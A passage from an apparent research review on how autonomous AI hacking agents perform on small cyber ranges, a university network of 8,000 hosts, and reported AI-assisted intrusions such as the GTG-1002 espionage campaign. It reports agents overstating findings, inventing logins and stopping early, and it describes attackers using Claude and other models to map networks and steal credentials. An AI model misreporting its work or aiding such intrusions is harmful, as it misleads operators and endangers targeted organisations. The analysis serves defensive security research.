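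Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, although it had performed best on The Last Ones only a few months earlier. Both networks are small, so the number of hosts is unlikely to explain the difference in its results. AISI had given Zero Energy much stronger protection than The Last Ones.

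Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake let the agents reach internal servers without first breaking into the hosts on the edge of the network. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff.

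These results count against the idea that agents succeed on ranges only because a designer has left a way in. They don't extend to large networks, because Zero Energy has no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that big organisations accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't regard the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

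### Networks of 6 to 30 hosts in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacking agent on a wider range of network sizes, both with and without defenders. The results here are from the tests without defenders.

On MHBench, the agent captured every flag (a hidden string that marks a captured target) on networks of 6 and 30 hosts. The 30-host network appears to be the one described earlier, with about three kinds of host, where an agent can repeat a successful move many times. On Dante, whose 15 hosts are more varied, the agent captured only 52% of the flags, even though the time guideline was about eight hours, compared with a 60-minute limit on MHBench.

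Across eight MHBench scenarios, the agent captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that it solved all the small and medium scenarios, which would fit with network size affecting performance. The 60-minute limit could produce the same pattern, since a scenario with many flags takes longer to finish even if none is hard to reach.

They also tested the agent on two private ranges made for professional and military exercises. It took over all 16 hosts in a scenario based on military intelligence and 11 of 13 in an enterprise scenario. Changing the model also had a large effect. A small model that the same team used as an attacker captured no flags on MHBench and 1 of 27 on Dante.

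### Why these scores can't be lined up by size

The table puts the results in order of network size.

| Range | Hosts | Limit per run | Best reported result without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, smaller network | 6 | 60 minutes | 100% of flags |
| Enterprise exercise | 13 | None | 11 of 13 hosts |
| Dante | 15 | About 8 hours | 52% of flags |
| Military exercise | 16 | None | 16 of 16 hosts |
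| AgentCyberRange | 15 to 23 | 500 steps and 2 hours | 31.7% of targets |
| The Last Ones | About 20 | 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 runs completed (May 2026) |
| MHBench, larger network | 30 | 60 minutes | 100% of flags |

The scores don't fall as the networks grow. The lowest are in the middle of the table, and the largest network listed has a perfect score. The table can't rule out that larger networks are harder to attack, because it leaves out the MHBench scenarios the agent didn't complete, and because almost everything else changes from row to row, including the model, the time allowed, the kinds of weakness and the definition of success. For example, finishing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is a stricter test than capturing one more flag on Dante.

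Differences in chain length, the number of steps that must succeed one after another, can easily be mistaken for an effect of network size. Suppose a tester runs the same agent on two ranges. One resembles the accountancy firm, with 15 hosts and a four-step route to the payroll database, and the other has 60 hosts and a twelve-step route. The agent completes any step 90% of the time, however many hosts surround it, so it finishes the first range in 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%, of runs and the second in 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%. A graph of success rate against network size would show a steep fall, caused entirely by the eight extra steps.

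Chain length can also hide a real effect. Suppose the extra hosts distract the agent and lower its success on each step from 90% to 80%, but the route through the 60-host range has only two steps. The agent would finish that range 64% of the time, almost as often as the small one, so the graph would be nearly flat. To detect the effect, the tester needs a 60-host range with four steps. The agent would finish it in 66% of runs if size made no difference, and in 41% if the extra hosts lowered its success on each step to 80%. RangeBench makes this kind of comparison by enlarging the network around each attack without changing the attack.

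Researchers can't correct for chain length just by counting steps, because steps vary in difficulty. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system in only seven steps, yet the newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for the 32-step The Last Ones. If the steps within each range were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would be about 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so the industrial equipment doesn't fully explain the range's difficulty.

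Most ranges also guarantee that a route exists. An agent on The Last Ones or AgentCyberRange never has to consider that the network might be secure, so it should always keep trying. Liu and colleagues told their agents to use as much of the 500-step budget as possible. A real attacker has to decide when to abandon a host, a subnet or the whole network. These ranges hardly test that decision, which earlier calculations suggest matters more when weak hosts are rare. Zero Energy is a partial exception because its designers didn't know of a route in advance, but its agents also had one fixed goal and a very large budget.

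The ranges contain few irrelevant hosts compared with a large organisation's network. AgentCyberRange has more than most, but each of its agents faces at most 17 decoys. The Last Ones allows 100 million tokens, or 5 million per host. On a network of 8,000 hosts, the same budget would allow 12,500 tokens per host, too few for an agent to examine every host closely and record what it found.

### What small ranges can still show

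Peng and colleagues reviewed the designs of multi-host benchmarks and judged that the benchmarks can't yet support conclusions about large enterprises. Their own experiments used web security puzzles, so they didn't measure how an agent's performance changes on a larger network. Newer ranges address part of this criticism. Some AgentCyberRange networks restart hosts during the attack, so an agent can lose its access, and others include a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Zero Energy is far from simple, but none of these ranges is large.

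Fixed-size ranges arguably measure skills that every large intrusion requires. AISI argues that real attacks need dozens of linked steps across several hosts and subnets, and that single-host puzzles test only isolated skills. Liu and colleagues built AgentCyberRange for much the same reason. An attacker among 8,000 hosts still has to gain a foothold, find a password there and recognise what it opens. An agent that takes over a wiki but doesn't read its pages would probably miss the same password in a larger company, which would have many more pages to read.

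This reply is convincing about chaining, but it doesn't address the criticism about size. A high score shows that an agent can follow a long route on a network where it can examine nearly every host. It doesn't show whether the agent could find the start of that route among thousands of hosts. A low score is also hard to generalize to large networks, because they may have shorter routes than the one a designer planted, and an attacker who would accept any foothold can take whichever route it finds first.

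The agents' wasted steps on AgentCyberRange are probably the most useful warning about larger networks, where the same habit would waste far more steps. An agent that spends 20 steps on each of 17 decoys uses 340 steps, about two-thirds of its budget, and can still finish a short route. At that rate, 400 false leads would take 8,000 steps, sixteen times the budget.

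## Evidence from real networks: a university test and reported intrusions

The published cyber ranges have about 50 hosts at most, so evidence about agents among thousands of hosts has to come from real networks. In the best controlled test, Lin and colleagues had agents and human professionals work on the same university network. The remaining evidence comes from published accounts by companies that caught intruders who were using AI.

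### A test among 8,000 hosts

The study by Lin and colleagues came out in December 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. It tested participants on Stanford University's computer science network, which has about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Outsiders can reach seven of the subnets, and the other five require a connection to the university's private network. The university scans for known weaknesses every month and enforces strict patching. Every participant received a student-level account, with roughly the access of an ordinary user.

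The human participants were ten security professionals, each paid $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work within four days. The study also introduced a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, in two versions. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other switched among five supervising models and gave the detailed work to Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten hours. They also ran Codex, Claude Code, Incalmo, and two research agents, CyAgent and MAPTA. They count these as six existing agents, probably because they ran CyAgent with two models.

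| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
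| Incalmo, Claude Code, MAPTA | 0 | 0 | none |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Five of its nine valid findings were critical. It would also come second on severity alone, and third on either technical difficulty or the number of valid findings, so its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The GPT-5 version finished ahead of half the professionals.

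The GPT-5 version cost $291 for its 16 hours, or about 4 cents per host, and the mixed version cost $944, or about 12 cents per host. These totals are roughly 20 and 60 times the maximum cost of an MHBench trial, on a network at least 160 times as large. Cost probably grew more slowly than the network because the agents never looked closely at most of the hosts.

### Agents that stopped early

Ten hours spread across 8,000 hosts is 4.5 seconds per host. No participant could examine everything, so the results depended on which hosts each participant looked at and how long it kept looking.

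Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that Codex judged itself finished after 17 minutes. CyAgent finished in under two hours with either model. Lin and colleagues found that these agents mostly submitted weaknesses that a scanner would flag, sometimes after one extra step to confirm them, and that they lost track of the overall task.

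Codex submitted four valid findings before stopping early, and two of them were apparently critical. The published list of findings labels this agent differently, but the severity and difficulty scores add up exactly to Codex's total. An attacker who would accept any foothold might have been satisfied after 17 minutes, but a penetration tester's client would not.

The models inside ARTEMIS also declared the work finished too soon. Lin and colleagues explain that an agent may decide that it has found enough, or that there is nothing more to find, with hours still left. ARTEMIS kept going largely because its software treats such a declaration as the end of a session and starts another from a summary of the last one. In the mixed version, the new session uses a different supervising model. ARTEMIS also writes a long list of tasks before the supervisor starts, which helps the supervisor stay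 on course.

Jones, one of the study's lead authors, reports in a post for Gray Swan that only ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after 8.5 hours. Gray Swan sells security testing for AI systems, so the post has a commercial purpose, but the paper confirms that the others finished early.

Incalmo had succeeded on 37 of 40 small networks in its developers' own tests, but in the university test it stalled in early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task graph, but they publish no log that would show whether the number of hosts, the mix of products or something else stopped it. The assignment also differed, because Incalmo had to reach critical assets on MHBench but find whatever weaknesses existed at the university. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so their zero scores are not evidence of how they perform on large networks.

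### The same model in different scaffolds

To compare the live test with ordinary benchmarks, Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. With GPT-5 it solved 48.6% of them, and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%. Those percentages are consistent with 18 and 17 tasks out of 37, and they attribute the difference to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 53.2 and CyAgent with GPT-5 scored 19.4.

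A plausible explanation is that the university network exposed weaknesses in CyAgent that don't show up in a puzzle. A puzzle on a single host has one target, an obvious end and so little work that it matters little whether the scaffold keeps notes, divides tasks among sub-agents or restarts after stopping too early. Each of those features could matter on a network with thousands of hosts, and ARTEMIS has all of them while CyAgent has none.

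The comparison doesn't prove that size was responsible. The university network also differed from the puzzles in its variety, its lack of a stated goal and how Lin and colleagues scored it. A puzzle is either solved or unsolved, whereas an agent on the live network keeps earning points as long as it finds things. ARTEMIS made only six valid findings to CyAgent's four, and most of its lead came from their severity, since two of its six were critical and all four of CyAgent's were medium. Each combination also ran only once on the live network. Running both scaffolds on a single small subnet of the same university would have helped to separate the effect of size from the other differences.

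Running time explains only part of the gap. With the same model, Codex scored twice as high as CyAgent, and it took about a sixth of the time if CyAgent used most of its two hours.

In CyAgent, GPT-5 solved more of Cybench than Claude Sonnet 4 did (45.9% against 35%), but Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the live network. The ARTEMIS version that used Sonnet 4 for its detailed work scored nearly twice as much as the GPT-5 version. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to the strength of the models, but the higher-scoring version also had five supervisors taking turns, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

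These reversals agree with the view in *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) that current benchmarks give limited guidance on which agents will do best against real targets. Most of the team work for the security company Ethiack. Because a single run of an unpredictable agent is a poor measure, they propose running each agent repeatedly and counting what it finds across all runs, which the university test could not do.

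### Which leads the participants followed

The ten professionals found 49 distinct weaknesses, and each found at least one critical weakness that gave system or administrator access. This fits the prediction that a large network almost always has some way in, even when its owner patches regularly.

Most participants found the same two weaknesses, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The professionals submitted 69 valid findings in total. The two common weaknesses were probably an open remote console, which eight people found, and a server management controller, which six found. If so, the other 47 weaknesses account for 55 findings, an average of about 1.2 each.

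With so little overlap, there were probably many more weaknesses to find. To estimate how many species a survey missed, ecologists sometimes square the number seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. If no other weakness was found more than twice, 39 weaknesses were found once and 8 were found twice, and the formula gives about 95 that everyone missed. More overlap on a few weaknesses would raise the estimate. The estimate is rough because professionals don't search at random, and the study encouraged them to look for severe weaknesses first.

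The count is also a rare check on how common weak hosts are. If each of the 49 weaknesses affected one host, 0.6% of the hosts were weak, close to the 0.5% in the earlier triage example. The true share is probably higher, because some weaknesses affected several hosts and the professionals surely missed others.

ARTEMIS began with a light scan of the whole network, then scanned the hosts that looked interesting more closely. Whenever a scan found something promising, the supervisor sent a sub-agent to investigate and continued with other work. On average, 2.8 sub-agents ran at once, with a maximum of eight.

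Human participants had to follow leads mostly one at a time, and sometimes lost track of them. The second-ranked professional saw a directory server (a server that stores an organisation's accounts) in the first scan results. It was described in a log entry as less interesting but worth investigating later, but the professional never returned to it. Other participants reported a weakness there. ARTEMIS identified a weak directory server and began investigating it immediately. Working in parallel therefore reduces one state-tracking problem, because an agent doesn't have to remember a lead that a sub-agent is already following.

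This is a single comparison, and Lin and colleagues chose it because the professional's approach resembled ARTEMIS's. The lost lead also did limited harm, as the professional still outscored every agent but one. Parallel work also doesn't remove the need to prioritize. Lin and colleagues don't report how many sub-agents chased leads that came to nothing, which would be the most useful number for estimating how much effort agents waste on false leads in a large network.

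The best professionals were also more likely to use one finding to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on. Moving on works well when the assignment is to list as many weaknesses as possible, but an intruder who wanted one particular database would need to go deeper from each foothold. The university test provides little evidence of how well an agent could do that among 8,000 hosts.

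ARTEMIS also submitted more wrong findings. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions failed review, one of them because it was a duplicate. Two of the mixed version's 11 and two of the professionals' 71 also failed. In one case, ARTEMIS took a server's "success" reply as proof that a default password had worked, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

These errors got past a separate module that tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. About two-thirds of the submissions from the two versions were valid. This share isn't directly comparable with the 7% in the earlier example of a large network with few weak hosts, because that example counted raw leads and ARTEMIS had already discarded an unknown number of leads before it submitted anything.

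### What ARTEMIS found when it had hints

Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They asked the GPT-5 version to look for each one at five levels of hints, with up to two hours per attempt. The least informative level gave only the host. The table shows the published results of the 20 trials.

| Hints | Open mail relay | Database flaw in a web application | Script flaw in a records page | Open remote console |
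|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Medium | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Low | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Informational only | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Host only | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

ARTEMIS found each weakness at least once, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. When ARTEMIS was given the name of the host, it no longer had to choose among 8,000, but it found only one of the four weaknesses. Better target choice alone would therefore not have been enough, because the agent also had to notice which of a host's several flaws was the important one.

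The paper's table gives the results above for the remote console, but according to its text, ARTEMIS found the console with medium and high hints. The table is probably right, because Lin and colleagues write that ARTEMIS submitted nothing in four trials, and the table contains four such trials only if the high-hint attempt on the console is one of them. If so, ARTEMIS found the console when it knew only the host and missed it with the fullest hints, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each combination was tried only once, so chance could easily have affected other entries too.

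Lin and colleagues also suggest that ARTEMIS missed targets because it moved on after finding something else on the same host, noting that trials with more submissions tended to miss the target. The published counts only partly support this. Successful and unsuccessful trials both averaged 1.75 submissions, but the unsuccessful average rises to 2.6 without the four trials that had no submissions. Leaving those out is reasonable if ARTEMIS ran out of time in them. The best example is the database flaw, where ARTEMIS submitted six other findings in one trial without finding the target.

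### Two unusual devices

The university network included small devices that let an administrator see and control a computer's screen from a web page. Eight of the ten professionals found that one of these remote consoles gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, had difficulty with the graphical page. It searched the web for known flaws in that version of the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and missed the serious problem visible on the screen.

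An old server produced the opposite result. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer for maintaining the machine remotely. Six professionals found a weakness in a controller with a modern web page. An older controller had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that current browsers would not open its page. Lin and colleagues report that the professionals gave up there and no human found the weakness on that controller, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in without a browser. However, their list of findings includes reports by professionals about controllers of the same old generation, possibly on other machines.

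These cases show how variety affects an agent more clearly than any of the range experiments. A network of identical laptops would have contained neither device. ARTEMIS's approach failed on one unusual machine and helped on another, and nobody could have predicted that balance from the number of hosts. The cases can't show whether variety helps or hurts agents overall. Lin and colleagues expect better control of graphical interfaces to remove many difficulties like the first.

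### Limits of the university test

Each agent ran once on the live network, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten professionals are too few for statistical tests. The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat the next-ranked professional by 5.2 points, which is less than the score for a single critical weakness.

Professional penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, but participants here had only ten hours of active work. On a network of this size, extra days would probably have helped people who were still finding weaknesses at the end. More time might also have helped ARTEMIS, but Lin and colleagues don't report what it found in its last six hours.

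The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show how long ARTEMIS would have lasted against defenders who were trying to stop it. Large networks often have more monitoring than small ones, and an agent that scans thousands of hosts and follows eight leads at once may attract attention quickly.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues mention designing a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS with the second-highest-scoring professional, but they don't specify which version produced the published scores. If it was the second, its design benefited from a professional's experience of the same network, so its score could overestimate how well it would do on an unfamiliar one.

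Finally, the test used one network and models from 2025. The newer models that solved Zero Energy might do much better among 8,000 hosts, but Zero Energy is a small range, so solving it doesn't show whether they would.

### Network mapping in the GTG-1002 campaign

In the reported intrusions, no IT department was approving the attackers' actions. The best-known report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

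The operators ran groups of Claude Code agents. People chose the target organisations and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one successful intrusion, Claude mapped a network spanning several address ranges and identified databases and other valuable systems. Against other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services and web endpoints.

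Claude also tested stolen logins against internal systems and recorded which login opened which service, in effect mapping the trust relationships that scans mostly miss.

Anthropic gives no host counts. At five services per host, 500 services would come from 100 hosts, so its account doesn't show that Claude could handle thousands of hosts. Anthropic also doesn't explain why most of the 30 or so organisations were not breached. Some networks may have been too large or varied for the agents, and others may have had no usable weakness at the edge.

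The record keeping resembled methods researchers had tested separately. Software outside the model tracked the state of each attack and combined the results of many sessions. Claude wrote structured files that listed services, logins, stolen data and progress. It kept a separate context for each organisation, so details of one network didn't fill its context window while it worked on another. The operators could resume an attack after days of interruption or hand it to someone else. Nobody tested the system with parts removed, so its contribution to the successes is unknown.

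The records were also unreliable. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have logins that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check all its claims. An invented login does more damage in a permanent record than in a single reply, because later sessions may plan around it. ARTEMIS's false login was the same kind of error, made by a different system on different networks, so the problem probably isn't specific to either system.

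In Anthropic's example of a typical attack sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Review is quick with one network and a few claims to check. If false claims increased with the number of hosts, review would take longer, though a tester could shorten it by having software try each login.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that researchers doubted how much the AI had done alone. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's disclosure because the company had published no technical traces that others could check. Only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, so it could not observe what the operators did with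 other tools.

### Intrusions reported in 2026

Later reports are better documented. One is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. It describes a much less skilled intruder, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that used at least two commercial AI services. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, the intruder broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries by trying common passwords.

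Inside a victim's network, the intruder ran a program that AI had apparently helped to write. It sorted the connected networks by size, listed their services and ranked the targets. Ordinary software thus did the scanning and first sorting of targets, as in the simulations where batch scanning worked best. The AI services also wrote attack plans with estimated success rates and a ranked tree of tasks. Once, the intruder gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including addresses and working logins, and asked how to reach more systems.

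The plans worked only where the network was easy to attack. The intruder's notes record repeated failures because services had been patched, ports were closed or a flaw didn't apply to the version of the operating system. Heterogeneous networks have more of this kind of variation. AWS says the intruder lacked the skill to adapt when conditions differed from the plan, so the failures can't be attributed to the AI alone.

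The intruder usually responded by moving on to an easier target, which makes sense for an attacker who would accept any victim. The intruder achieved scale by attacking many organisations and never needed to understand a large network completely. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same tools could find a specific database in a well-maintained network of 8,000 hosts.

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator used AI to attack nine Mexican government agencies. According to Check Point Research, investigators recovered 1,088 of the attacker's prompts, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The AI ran about five commands per prompt, so it worked with far less autonomy than an agent that runs alone for hours.

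TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* reports the security company Gambit's finding that the attacker also used a separate program to send data from the servers to an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 structured reports on 305 internal servers. If each report were 500 tokens long, together they would fill about 1.3 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token context window. Storing them in files let the attacker look at one server at a time.

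In Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said that the AI-written reports also specified which internal targets the operator should attack next and which logins to use. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account, unless the model treated a request to summarise server data as harmless.

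The 305 servers average about 34 per agency, close to the size of an MHBench network, though government agencies presumably have far more machines. The published figures don't show how the attacker chose those servers, how many others the AI dismissed, or how often its recommendations were wrong.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and later work among many sub-agents running in parallel. Between sessions, the system saved target lists, stolen logins, progress and standing instructions, and each round of reconnaissance added targets for the next.

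GTG-10007 and ARTEMIS therefore both use parallel sub-agents and keep records that survive a restart. This is some evidence that these features are useful for long operations. But Anthropic also reports that publicly available frameworks now provide much of this functionality, so different groups may be copying the same designs without testing them.

Two other cases show that similar targets and trust relationships can matter more than the number of hosts. A Russian-speaking group found one method that worked, and its agents repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 AI companies in four days. The companies were similar, so this resembled an attacker reusing one method on laptops built from the same template. In the other case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

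The Russian-speaking group re-tested its agents' findings to check that the access worked before adding them to its reports. This suggests that false findings were still a problem for attackers in 2026. Anthropic also says that people still choose the targets and review the results, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents shared messages with one another in a separate incident during OpenAI's own testing (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

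### What selective reporting hides

Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they "aren't typical misuse". An intrusion in which an agent got lost among thousands of hosts and gave up would rarely be included. These reports can show that something has happened at least once, but not how often it happens or fails.

Selective reporting can mislead readers about where agents succeed most often. Suppose attackers use agents against 500 small networks and 500 large ones, and succeed against 100 of the small ones (20%) and 25 of the large ones (5%). Companies then publish 40% of the intrusions into large networks, because those are newsworthy, and 2% of the intrusions into small ones. Readers will see ten intrusions into large networks and two into small ones, and might conclude that agents do best on large networks, although their success rate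 there is a quarter of the rate on small ones.

A few accounts mention failures. GTG-1002 succeeded against a handful of about 30 organisations, and a French-speaking activist in Anthropic's 2026 report got inside at least 14 of 42. But these accounts don't give the size of each organisation's network, so we can't tell whether larger networks were harder to attack. The activist's list may also leave out organisations that the agents had rejected early.

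Reports of intrusions cover only the attackers who were detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts, so the sample leaves out anyone they missed. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware never appears in a company's usage logs.

Careless attackers leave more evidence than careful ones. AWS learned about the firewall intruder's methods because the intruder left plans, victims' data and program code on a publicly accessible server. Investigators of the Mexican case recovered their material from servers the attacker controlled. Attackers who protect such files better may also run agents better, in which case the detailed accounts understate what skilled attackers achieve. Alternatively, skilled attackers may rely on AI less.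 The published cases are not enough to tell which is true.

The companies that published these accounts have a commercial interest in them, since Anthropic and Amazon sell AI services and Gambit and Check Point sell security. A dramatic account can advertise a company's vigilance or the need for its products, and an AI developer also has reason to stress that its safeguards worked. These interests don't make the accounts false. The commands and files recovered in the Mexican case are stronger evidence than a company's summary of its own logs, but outsiders would need access to them to count how many hosts the AI examined and how many of its leads were false.
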